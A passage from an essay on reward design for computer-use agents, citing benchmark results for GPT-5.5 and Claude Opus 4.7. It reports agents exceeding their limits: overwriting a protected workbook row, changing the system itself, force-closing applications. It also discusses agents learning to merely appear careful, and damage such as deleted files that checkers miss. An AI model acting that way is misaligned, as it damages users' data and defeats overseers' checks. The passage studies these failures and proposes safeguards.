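Scripts can also skip steps that an application would normally handle. GPT-5.5 edited the contents of a workbook file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. A checker that reads the workbook can catch that error even if scripts are allowed.

An agent that relies more on scripts isn't necessarily more reckless. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 devoted 78 percent of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, compared with 37 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but that Opus bypassed the visible interface in 45 of 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 27. Most of the difference came from changes to the system itself, which Opus made in 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 in six. The two forced applications to close about equally often. A penalty for using scripts would therefore miss much of the conduct that worried the benchmark's builders.

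### The case for rewarding only outcomes

The main argument against process rules is that a designer doesn't know the best method in advance. The CUA-Gym agents learned to combine several actions in one turn without any reward for doing so. A rule requiring a look at the screen after every click would have prevented this. For a similar reason, the checkpoints in *OSWORLD 2.0* don't prescribe a method. Process judges would also add errors to the reward, and an agent could learn to merely appear careful.

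This is a strong argument against scoring how an agent does the task, but a much weaker one against rules that protect everything outside the task. A rule that no other file may disappear still leaves the agent free to click, type or write a script, in any order. Deleted files and emails to the wrong people are also outcomes from the user's point of view, and the checker misses them only because its designer didn't include them.

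Catching damage that leaves no trace in the final state, as with the deleted and rebuilt workbook, does require a rule about actions. The rule can cover only the few kinds that are hard to undo, such as deleting, overwriting, sending, publishing and paying. A program can log most of these as they happen, and the designer can leave ordinary clicks unscored.
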